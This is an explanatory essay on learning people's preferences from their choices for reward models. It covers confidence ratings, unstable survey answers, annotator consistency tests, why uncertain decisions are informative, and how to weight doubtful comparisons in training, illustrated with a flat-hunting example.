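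The logistic choice model meets the condition. Raising β makes the better option more likely to be chosen in every pair with unequal rewards, so choices become better, more confident and less random. A learner that uses this model can therefore treat doubt, inconsistency and poor decisions as the same thing, but only because the model assumes that they go together.

Confidence and quality also match when people get the same reward for any right answer, regardless of how much the options differ. Many psychology experiments do this, for example by paying people to say which of two lines is longer. Average confidence then equals the average payment as a share of the maximum, though the randomness of people's choices can still vary separately. Results from such experiments may not apply to choosing a flat, where a wrong choice can leave Ana slightly or much worse off.

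Ana's site might do better to ask how much compensation she would need to switch to the other flat. Chambers and colleagues prove that the average answer, measured in units of reward, is always twice the improvement over choosing at random. In the gamble above, the improvement is 0.5, so Ana would need 1, which is the difference between the gamble's average worth of 2 and the certain flat's worth of 1. In practice, the site would have to ask about money, such as how much lower the other flat's rent must be. The result then depends on Ana answering accurately and on each extra euro being worth about the same to her.

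The theorem doesn't show how often the measures diverge in real life. It also assumes that people understand the confidence question perfectly, and the two teams of economists disagree about whether they do.

### A learner that uses stated confidence

A learner can also keep the doubtful choices and give them less weight. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which game-controller vibrations a person likes. The vibrations vary in intensity, rhythm, sharpness and the balance between the controller's two motors. The person feels two vibrations, picks one and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. After 40 comparisons, the system recommends a vibration. It builds on a robot learner from *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025), which also included people's uncertainty in its model of their preferences.

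The vibration system uses a choice model much like the logistic one:

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(2λ² + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and λ is a small allowance for other noise. The person's rating determines σ, so low confidence has the same effect as a low β. The table shows the model's probability that a person picks the better of two vibrations whose rewards differ by 1, ignoring λ.

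| Confidence rating | σ | Chance of picking the better vibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.01 | almost 100% |

A choice with a rating of 1 barely affects the estimated rewards, while a choice with a rating of 5 almost forces the model to rank the chosen vibration higher. If someone absent-mindedly picks the wrong vibration and taps 5, the error will badly distort the estimates. Zhang and colleagues set the values of σ using pilot studies and simulations, and used the same values for everyone. They acknowledge this as a limitation, since one person's 3 may be another's 5, and suggest adjusting the values to each user.

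The model treats all doubt as noise, even when it comes from a near tie. The team's simulation couldn't show whether discounting unreliable choices helps or hurts, because the simulated user always picked the better vibration and doubted its choice only when the two rewards were close.

The team then tested the system on 13 people, who each took about 13 minutes to make the 40 comparisons. Each person then made four more choices, and the system predicted 48 of the 52 correctly (92.3%). Some of these choices were easy, such as one between the vibrations that the system ranked best and worst among a small sample, and another that repeated an earlier pair with the sides swapped. When people adjusted the settings by hand to make their favourite vibration, the system ranked it above about 81% of possible vibrations on average.

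These results show that the system can learn people's tastes from a short session. They don't show that the confidence ratings helped, because the team didn't compare the system with a version that ignored them. The simplest check would be to fit the same 40 choices with and without the ratings and see which version better predicted new choices. That check would need more and harder test pairs, since the system got only four of the 52 pairs wrong.

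## Can people answer without having a preference at all?

Asking Ana how confident she is makes sense only if she has a preference to be confident about. Suppose the site asks whether she would rather have a heat pump or a gas boiler. She has never thought about heating, but she has to pick one to continue, so she does.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many people answer policy questions on which they have no opinion, and he called such answers non-attitudes. He had found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. People without an opinion might answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

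In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme possibility, which he called the construction of preference. People often have no ready-made preference, so when asked, they build one from whatever the question brings to mind. If the site mentions that heat pumps hum, Ana may think about noise and choose the boiler. If it mentions running costs, she may choose the heat pump. Both answers reflect something she cares about, but neither shows what she would choose after weighing noise against cost. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes a similar account of opinion surveys, in which people hold conflicting considerations and answer from the ones on their minds at that moment.

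### How often people change their answers

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured how many people give different answers when asked the same two-option question twice. This test works only if nothing relevant happens in between, people don't remember the first question, and those who drop out answer as consistently as those who stay. A long gap helps people forget, but it also gives them time to learn something new or leave the study. Jenke and King therefore mostly repeated the question a few screens later, following Clayton and colleagues, who had found that the two answers matched about 77% of the time.

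Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. The rate has hardly changed since 1948, when researchers asked voters in Elmira, New York, about their vote twice, a month apart. Between 11% and 33% of them changed their answer, depending on what the people who dropped out would have said.

Two different accounts could explain why 23% of people changed their answer. In the first, 46% of people have no preference and answer at random, so half of them change, while the other 54% always give the same answer. In the second, everyone has a preference and picks their favourite 87% of the time, so about 23% change (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). Asking a third time would not help, because both accounts predict that about 65% of people would give the same answer all three times. After ten askings, 54% of people would never have changed their answer under the first account, but only 24% under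 the second. Feldman (1989) described a related problem in *Measuring Issue Preferences*. Researchers had argued for over 20 years about whether unstable answers came from missing opinions or measurement error, but their surveys questioned people three times, which did not provide enough information to test either model properly.

Jenke and King reject the idea that noisy answers on major political issues come mainly from missing opinions. Decades of research have found systematic, repeatable patterns in people's opinions, and attempts to change those opinions usually fail. This argument is good for issues that voters have heard debated for years, but weaker for unfamiliar questions such as Ana's choice of heating. Jenke and King accept that everyone lacks preferences on some subjects.

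They also tested whether people were building their answers from whatever was on their minds. Some participants saw the same extra question just before answering each time, so that both answers would start from the same thoughts. This made almost no difference to how often they changed their answers. The result is some evidence against this being the main cause of the changes, but the repeated question was identical both times and would already have brought similar thoughts to mind.

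Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide, even when they know which option is better. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote in four races. A was the better bet every time, but 45% of people chose A in fewer than four races. Across eight such experiments, about half of participants mixed their choices. Some may have thought that spreading their votes was prudent. Still, people can clearly give mixed answers when they know which option is better, so mixed answers don't prove that a preference is missing.

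Inattention explains some of the instability. People who spent two seconds on a question changed their answer about half the time, as if they had flipped a coin. The rate fell as people took longer, but it levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds.

### What a repeated question can detect

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They propose four variants of the repeat test.

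| What changes the second time | What a different answer may mean |
|---|---|
| Only the time | The person has no preference, or wavers between close options |
| The wording | The person built the answer from the words of the question |
| The order of the options | The person favours a position on the page, or didn't read closely |
| The question, but not the value behind it | The person has no settled position on that value |

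None of these tests reliably catches an annotator who consistently misreads the criterion. Suppose a developer asks which answer is more helpful, meaning more useful for solving the user's problem, and one annotator takes "helpful" to mean comforting. She will pick the more comforting answer today and next month, whichever order the answers appear in. Her preference is real, but it isn't about usefulness, and a learner that favors the most consistent annotators will give her mistake extra weight. Rewording the question would expose the mistake only if the new wording replaced "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and using statistical checks to find questions that mean different things to different groups.

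For routine work, they recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost. They consider 15–20 repeats per annotator enough for a reliable score, which is optimistic. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate of agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere from about 55% to 95%, so the test would identify only the most erratic people.

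### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Few datasets for training AI systems contain repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two that do. One is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, in which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with chatbots and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The other is from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

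Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold and find that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent. The larger count probably includes different replies to the same message, because PRISM participants rated up to four chatbots' replies to each opening message. If so, many of the people counted as inconsistent were rating a good reply above a poor one.

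The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that the two requests mean the same thing in only three pairs. In the other four, one request is more harmful, such as the more graphic of two requests for a story about cruelty to a cat. About 106 of the 240 ratings counted as inconsistent came from people who correctly rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher.

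The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. For these, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The rewording lowered the average rating by 15 points, which suggests it affected many people in the same way. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. Some of these people must have rated the first version higher and others the second, as they would if they were unsure or rating carelessly.

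### The 44 identical replies

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same chatbot to the same message, two ratings at least 15 points apart. They then classified each case.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
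| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The 57% comes from 44 cases that include only people whose ratings differed widely, so it does not estimate how common non-attitudes are. Kirk and colleagues had already examined another 44 cases in which a participant rated identical replies, without selecting for disagreement. Most of these participants gave the replies nearly the same score, with a median difference of 1 point and a difference of about 6 points or less in three-quarters of the cases.

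The classification also depends on judgements about content. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a stable preference that someone might plausibly hold about the exchange. They put all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries in that category, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or tasks. This split follows largely from how they defined the categories, though they take it as a sign that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same ratings.

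The 44 cases also probably don't test stability over time. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same chatbot at each turn, and a chatbot can easily produce the same short reply twice. Many of the 44 cases may therefore be ratings of identical replies shown together. A participant might move the sliders apart because they think they are supposed to pick a winner, and we can't infer from that how they would rate the same reply a month later.

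A real delayed test would be possible, since *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants for a new experiment two years later. People would hardly remember individual replies after so long, but their tastes in chatbots may have changed by then, and those who returned may have been steadier than those who didn't.

### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

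Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. To support this, they use a different measure that involves no repeated questions. They group the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculate the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They then divide it by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A low ratio means the person rated requests on the same theme similarly.

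People with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than people above it. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent annotators are systematically more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out.

However, a consistent annotator can also have a high ratio. Li and colleagues wrote requests that range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful person should rate requests on the same theme differently. The upper limit of the scale can also make harsh annotators look more consistent than lenient ones. Suppose eleven requests deserve ratings of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the five that deserve the highest ratings concern self-harm. A harsh annotator adds 30 points to every rating and a lenient one subtracts 30, but ratings must stay between 0 and 100. The harsh annotator rates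 the self-harm requests 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient one rates them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The ratio is 0.03 for the harsh annotator and 0.36 for the lenient one, though both are perfectly consistent in applying their standards.

In a theme of mostly mild requests, the bottom of the scale would have the opposite effect. So some of the correlation may be real, but the study doesn't show how much.

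Filtering out inconsistent annotators also changed fewer verdicts than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of the requests. According to their appendix, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but a developer would apply only the first filter.

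Even the 11.3% may be due more to annotators' leniency than to their inconsistency. The filter removed the half of the annotators who gave lower ratings, which would have changed some verdicts however consistent those annotators were. Li and colleagues had also aimed to take 84% of their requests from the middle of the harm range, where a small shift in the ratings can reverse a verdict. In a dataset with more clear-cut requests, the same filter would probably change fewer verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

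### A weak preference or none

The logistic model already allows for inconsistent choices, so a defender could argue that answers given without a preference aren't a problem. If an annotator picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the model estimates a reward difference of about 1.1, which is a weak preference for A. If she has no preference and picks each answer half the time, it correctly estimates a difference of zero.

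Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, since the variation reflects considerations the annotator actually weighs. They object that the model can't detect two other cases. In one, the annotator has no preference and the variation reveals nothing about her values. In the other, her answers depend on something the learner should ignore, such as the wording or the order.

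The first objection matters little for a single pair, where zero is a reasonable estimate, but it matters more when a reward model generalises from one pair to others. Suppose an annotator doesn't care how a chatbot says hello and picks at random between two greetings, one friendlier than the other. Her picks will lower the model's estimate of how much she values friendliness, including in conversations about a bereavement, where she values it a great deal.

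The second objection is stronger. Suppose Ana always picks whichever flat appears first, and the site happens to show flat A first in 75 of 100 displays. The record contains 75 picks of A, as it would if she had a weak preference for it, and the model infers the same difference of 1.1. If the preference is real, she will pick A about 75% of the time in either order. If she is only following the order, she will pick A whenever it comes first and never when it comes second. A few displays in each order would distinguish the two cases, but only if the site records which flat it showed first.

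## When does an uncertain choice reveal more than a confident one?

A learner that discounts every hesitant choice would lose some of its best evidence. People hesitate when they don't know how things will turn out and when they value the options almost equally. In both situations, their choices can show how much they value one thing compared with another, while easy choices often show only which one they prefer.

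### Decisions with unknown outcomes

An emergency doctor treats a patient with a 99% chance of having a heart attack and doesn't treat one with a 1% chance. Almost any doctor would do the same, so these decisions reveal very little about how she weighs a missed heart attack against a needless treatment. If she also treats a patient at 45% and doesn't treat one at 35%, she may be much less sure of those decisions, but they reveal her priorities quite precisely.

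Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse yes-or-no decisions of this kind. Their learner sees the information the doctor had about each patient and whether she treated them. It also knows how likely a heart attack is given that information, but it doesn't need to know who really had one. Its task is to find c, which measures the doctor's trade-off:

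c = cost of a needless treatment / (cost of a needless treatment + cost of a missed heart attack)

If we scale the two losses to add up to 1, a needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. For a patient whose chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating. Treating is better when q is above c, so the probability at which the doctor starts to treat equals c, her trade-off between the two errors.

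She treats at 45% but not at 35%, so c lies between those two figures, and she considers a missed heart attack 1.2 to 1.9 times as bad as a needless treatment. Her decisions at 99% and 1% alone would leave the ratio anywhere from about 0.01 to 99.

Ana's choices can work the same way. Suppose a flat near the planned tram line costs €100 a month more than another and would save her twenty minutes if the line opened. If she knew the line would open, taking the flat would show only that she values the twenty minutes at more than €100 a month. If she takes the flat when the line has a 30% chance of opening but not when it has a 20% chance, she values the twenty minutes at between €333 and €500 a month.

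The learner needs to see patients whose chances are close to c. If every patient's chance is either 0% or 100%, doctors with very different priorities make identical decisions, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then find c reliably, however many decisions it observes. Otherwise, this many decisions are enough:

number of decisions = ln(2/δ) / (density × ε)

Here ε is the margin of error, δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it, and the density measures how common patients near the threshold are. The density equals 1 if patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In that case, the learner needs 74 decisions to find c to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it needs 738.

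The learner needs to see only one patient just above the threshold and one just below it. Halving the margin of error therefore only doubles the number of decisions needed, whereas averaging noisy answers would take four times as many. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on their formula by more than a constant factor.

When cases are uncertain, the learner also doesn't have to assume that the doctor decides optimally. In a clear case, she can go wrong only by slipping at random or by consistently making the wrong decision, and neither is realistic. Uncertain cases allow more ordinary mistakes, such as ignoring some of the test results. If she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, her decisions still follow a threshold, but it applies to the chance of a heart attack given those two measurements. A learner that knows which measurements she uses can calculate that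 chance for each patient and find c by the same formula.

A learner that doesn't know which measurements she uses needs more decisions, and halving the margin of error can take four times as many. Sometimes no number of decisions is enough. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, someone who uses only one measurement and has a c of 0.4 makes exactly the same decisions as someone who uses only a different one and has a c of 0.6.

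Laidlaw and Russell prove these results mathematically and report no experiments. They also assume the doctor never makes a mistake. If she treats at 45%, doesn't treat at 35%, and once treats a patient at 10% because she picked up the wrong chart, no value of c fits all three decisions. A learner working with real doctors would need to add a model of noise.

They also assume that the doctor judges the odds correctly, but Enke and Graeber found that people in doubt pull their estimates of probability towards the middle. If the doctor's true c is 30% but she moves every estimate halfway towards 50%, she will mistake a 10% chance for a 30% chance and start treating when the real chance is 10%. The learner will then conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, when she considers it 2.3 times as bad.

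### Close calls

Near ties are informative for a similar reason. Suppose the nearer flat in each pair now costs more. Ana still values living ten minutes closer to work at 2, and the site already has her value for €100 a month, which is 1. Ten minutes is therefore worth €200 a month to her, and the site's task is to find this exchange rate.

Statisticians measure how much a choice helps with such an estimate by its Fisher information. In the logistic model, the information that one choice gives about the value of a feature is

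information = β² × x² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that Ana picks the nearer flat and x is the difference between the two flats in that feature. Here x is 1, for ten minutes. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the total information. With β = 1, the rent affects the information as follows. The last column shows what the site would infer from each kind of pair if Ana made 40% of her picks at random and the site didn't allow for it.

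| Extra rent for the nearer flat | Chance that Ana picks it when attentive | Information per attentive choice | Inferred value of ten minutes if 40% of picks are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 88% | 0.105 | €99 |
| €200 | 50% | 0.25 | €200 |
| €400 | 12% | 0.105 | €301 |
| €600 | 2% | 0.018 | €468 |

When the nearer flat costs €200 more, Ana would pick it 50% of the time if ten minutes were worth €200 to her, and 62% of the time if they were worth €250. When it costs €600 more, those shares would be 1.8% and 2.9%, a difference that is hard to detect. To estimate the value of ten minutes to her to within about €50, the site would need 64 choices at €200 or about 900 at €600. A few choices at €600 show little more than that ten minutes is worth less than €600 to her.

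Close calls are also less vulnerable to random picks. At €200, Ana's considered picks and her random ones both split evenly, so the random picks don't move the estimate. They do make each choice less informative, even if the site knows how many there are. When 40% of picks are random, the information per choice falls from 0.25 to 0.09 at €200, but from 0.018 to 0.0007 at €600. This protection requires the picks to be truly random. If Ana picks the farther flat in four out of five doubtful cases because it is in the familiar district, the site will infer €151 from her choices at €200.

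The site learns little from a close call between nearly identical options. If two flats have the same rent and are 25 and 26 minutes from work, Ana picks the nearer one 55% of the time, but x is only 0.1, so the choice carries a hundredth as much information as the one at €200. The most informative close calls are between options that differ a lot in ways that cancel out. If rents were always equal, the site would learn most from flats about 12 minutes apart, and Ana would pick the nearer one 92% of the time.

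Chatbot developers already look for close choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the common method of asking annotators about the pairs of answers where the reward model is least confident. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and two datasets. Methods based on the information formula, which favour pairs that are both different and hard to predict, gave better and steadier results than choosing the pairs closest to 50%. But existing reward models judged the pairs in place of people, so the experiment can't show how annotators would cope with a long series of hard comparisons as they got tired.

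Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the decisions that reveal most about a person's trade-offs are probably also the hardest to make. A developer who pays for hard comparisons still has to be careful about discounting hesitant answers, because ignoring them would discard much of the information the developer paid to collect.

### What makes a choice strong evidence

A choice made without any doubt can still be highly informative if people with different values would have chosen differently. If the site's estimate of what ten minutes are worth to Ana ranges from €0 to €600, asking whether they are worth an extra €300 can narrow that range a lot, however quickly and confidently she answers.

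In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), Jern, Lucas and Kemp tested whether people judge evidence this way. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of candy. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X.

They gave the highest rank to choosing one piece of X over a bag of four other candies. Among the choices that could reveal anything about X, they gave the lowest rank to choosing X and three other candies over a bag with one piece. Most people would take four candies over one whatever they thought of X, just as most doctors would treat a patient at 99%.

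Jern and colleagues predicted these rankings by combining the logistic choice model with Bayes' rule, which compares how probable a choice is for someone who likes X with how probable it is overall. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the students' average rankings. Predictions based only on how probable the choice was for someone who liked X best correlated at −0.51, and predictions based only on how surprising the choice was correlated at 0.74.

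Another 42 students did the same task with electric shocks instead of candy, judging how well the person tolerated shock X. The correlation was lower, at 0.90, and for 21 of the 39 students in the analysis, a rule based on a single feature of the choices fitted better than the model. Both results concern how observers judge evidence. The experiment couldn't check whether the students were right about the people making the choices, because those people were hypothetical.

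In a later experiment, 30 people judged that someone who had made the same choice repeatedly probably liked X more than someone who had made it once. If people always took the option they liked best, we would learn nothing new from a repeated choice. The participants seem to have allowed that a single choice might be a slip or have some hidden reason.

### Telling a near tie from a random pick

When β is 0, Ana picks at random, and the information formula gives 0 whatever the options are. Her picks split evenly, as they would if she had considered two options carefully and found them equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that someone's picks can be as unpredictable as possible and still reveal nothing about their values. Partial inattention also reduces the information sharply, because β is squared. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 cuts the information in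 an evenly split choice to a sixteenth of its value, or 0.016, which is less than Ana provides when she is attentive and rejects the nearer flat at €600.

An uncertain choice can be informative when the doubt comes from a near tie or an unknown outcome, but it reveals little or nothing when the doubt comes from inattention or the lack of a preference. A single choice isn't enough to tell which of these caused the doubt.

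Repeating the question helps identify doubt about outcomes. If Ana is unsure only about the tram and weighs the same odds the same way each time, she should usually give the same answer. If she taps at random, she will change her answer half the time.

But repeating the question can't distinguish a near tie from a random pick, because both produce an even split. Xing shows that repeated answers to one question reveal only the product of β and the reward difference. When that product is 0, either factor could be 0. To find out which, the site has to change the question, for example by changing the rent. The table shows how often Ana would pick the nearer flat.

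| Extra rent for the nearer flat | Attentive (β = 1) | Partly attentive (β = 0.25) | Random (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 88% | 62% | 50% |
| €200 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| €400 | 12% | 38% | 50% |

At €200, attentive, partly attentive and random choices all look the same. Ten answers at €0 and ten at €400 would usually be enough to tell attentive choices from random ones, though identifying partial attention would take more answers.

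Xing also examined existing data in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles and so knew how much the bars differed, which makes it possible to estimate β for each person. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Because information depends on β², an answer to a near tie from the most consistent person carried 36 times as much information as one from the least consistent. Xing's main finding is that response times gave some indication of how much the bars differed, while a single choice gave almost none. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when they differed most.

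Nobody can measure how much more Ana values one flat than another as precisely as they can measure the angle of a bar. Changing the rent is a reasonable substitute, but it shows only whether she is paying attention to the rent. If she missed the note at the bottom of the listing that the nearer flat is above a nightclub, her choices would still respond normally to the rent, and the site would infer that she doesn't mind the nightclub. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close", and warns that they are especially important for AI safety, since a fluent answer can contain a serious error that annotators don't notice.

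Mistaking a hidden difference for a small one can even change which answer gets the highest score. In an example from Xing, three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone who examines them properly. Suppose annotators prefer the best answer to the middle one 60% of the time and the middle one to the worst 88% of the time, but prefer the best to the worst only 60% of the time because that difference is hard to spot. The majority is right about every pair, but a logistic model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons scores the middle answer 1.11, the best 0.99 and the worst 0.

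More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this. Xing suggests studying whether more time, better information or help from an AI system would make annotators' comparisons more informative. Ana's site could more simply ask her again with the nightclub mentioned in the first line of the listing.

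## How can a doubtful choice be given less weight?

Ana's site often can't ask her again. It has only her past answers and some sign of which ones she was unsure about, such as a low confidence rating, and it has to decide how much the unsure answers should count.

### Four treatments

In maximum likelihood, every choice adds the logarithm of its probability to the total that the learner maximises. Let d be the reward of the option Ana picked minus the reward of the one she rejected, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function. When β = 1, an ordinary choice adds ln σ(d). The gradient is the rate at which this amount grows as d increases, so it measures how strongly the choice pushes the estimate of d upward.

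| Treatment | What the choice adds | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choice | ln σ(d) | 1 − σ(d) |
| Discard it | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood weight w | w × ln σ(d) | w × (1 − σ(d)) |
| Lower β | ln σ(βd) | β × (1 − σ(βd)) |
| Mixture with a share ε of random picks | ln[(1 − ε)σ(d) + ε/2] | (1 − ε)σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) / [(1 − ε)σ(d) + ε/2] |

Discarding a choice is the same as giving it a likelihood weight of 0. A weight between 0 and 1 reduces the choice's influence, but the learner still assumes that Ana made it as reliably as all the others. Lowering β for that choice or using a mixture model changes that assumption.

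### Ana's 200 choices

Suppose Ana chooses between 200 pairs of flats, each pair with equal rents and commutes that differ by ten minutes. She feels sure about 100 of the choices and takes the nearer flat in 90 of them. She feels unsure about the other 100 and takes the nearer flat in 60. The estimate of θ from the sure choices alone is ln(90/10), or 2.20.

The table shows what happens when the site adds the unsure choices. The last three columns give the pulls at θ = 2.20, where the sure choices balance, so any remaining pull comes from the unsure ones.

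| Treatment of the unsure choices | Estimate of θ | Pull of one nearer pick | Pull of one farther pick | Combined pull of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the sure ones | 1.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 | −30 |
| Likelihood weight 0.25 | 1.66 | +0.025 | −0.225 | −7.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 2.12 | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.85 |
| Mixture with ε = 0.75 | 2.20 | +0.038 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Discard | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The likelihood weight removes only part of the attenuation. A θ of 2.20 predicts that Ana will take the nearer flat in 90% of the unsure pairs, but she took it in 60%. The weight makes this mismatch count for a quarter as much but doesn't explain it, so the estimate still falls below 2.20. The estimate is the θ that fits the weighted share, (90 + 0.25 × 60) / (100 + 0.25 × 100), or 84%. If she had made 1,000 unsure choices in the same proportions, the estimate would drop to 0.78. With the original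 100 unsure choices, a weight of 0.05 would raise the estimate to 2.05, and only a weight of 0 would raise it to 2.20.

With β at 0.25 and θ at 2.20, the learner predicts that she will pick the nearer flat in 63% of the unsure pairs, close to the observed 60%. With the mixture, it predicts that a quarter of her picks will follow her preference and the rest will split evenly, which gives exactly the observed share (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%).

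We chose an ε of 0.75 to produce that match. If the site had to estimate ε from these 200 choices, the unsure ones would determine ε and add no information about θ, so the mixture would have the same effect as discarding them. The mixture does better than discarding them only if the site estimates ε from other data, perhaps repeated questions or pairs with different rents.

The mixture is also right only if three-quarters of the unsure picks were random. Suppose instead that Ana thought about all of them, and was unsure because the farther flats had balconies, which the site has no data on. The 60% would then reflect a real reward advantage of ln(60/40), or 0.41, for the nearer flats, but the site's estimate would be more than five times as large.

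Or suppose that three-quarters of the unsure picks ignore the commute, but four out of five of those go to the farther flat because it is in the familiar district. Ana would then take the nearer flat in about 37 or 38 of the 100 unsure pairs, and the mixture would give a θ of 1.95. FactorBT, a 2019 model for crowdsourced comparisons, allows for this kind of tendency. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes FactorBT as replacing the even split with a probability that depends on irrelevant features, such as an option's position on the screen. The model learns separately for each person how much these features matter. But someone has to list the irrelevant features first, and the familiar district may matter to Ana.

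### Low β, mixture or discard?

A low β and a mixture can both reproduce the 60%, but they predict different choices for easier pairs. If one flat were nearer by forty minutes instead of ten, a β low enough to fit the 60% would predict that Ana takes it 84% of the time, while the mixture would predict only 62%.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses both kinds of error to test robots that learn from comparisons. One simulated teacher follows the logistic model. Another gives the wrong answer 10% or 15% of the time, even on easy comparisons, so some of its answers can't be explained by any reward function. A low β suits a person who hesitates less as the options become more different, while a mixture suits someone who sometimes answers carelessly even when the choice is easy.

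Discarding Ana's unsure choices requires no theory of why she was unsure, but it loses information. If three-quarters of her 100 unsure choices were random, the loss is tiny, because together they provide about as much information about θ as two sure choices. If she was instead choosing with a β of 0.25, they provide about as much as 16. Discarding is much worse when her doubt is concentrated in one topic. If she felt unsure about every pair that involved a quiet street, the site would have no choices left for estimating how much she values quiet. Discarding also biases the estimate if she feels unsure more often after picking one kind of flat, as with the flat near the planned tram line.

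### Weights from agreement and disagreement

Chatbot developers sometimes ask several annotators to compare the same pair of answers, and can then give the pair more weight when the annotators agree more. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighting to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

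One method first estimates how often each annotator answers A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. The true preferences are unknown, so the method estimates them from the annotators' answers, uses those estimates to calculate each annotator's reliability, and repeats both steps. It then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and gives each remaining pair a likelihood weight that rises with agreement among the reliable annotators.

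The formula discounts disputed pairs only mildly. If five equally reliable annotators all agree, its basic form gives the pair a weight of 0.88. If they split three to two, the weight is 0.51, so the disputed pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one. Using the unscaled agreement score would give weights of 1 and 0.03, which nearly discards the disputed pair. In the experiments, this harsher version did no better than ordinary DPO after a correction for answer length, though it also weakened the training signal overall.

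The team also tested their method against discarding the comparisons in which annotators expressed the least confidence. They used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
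| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Discard low-confidence comparisons | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
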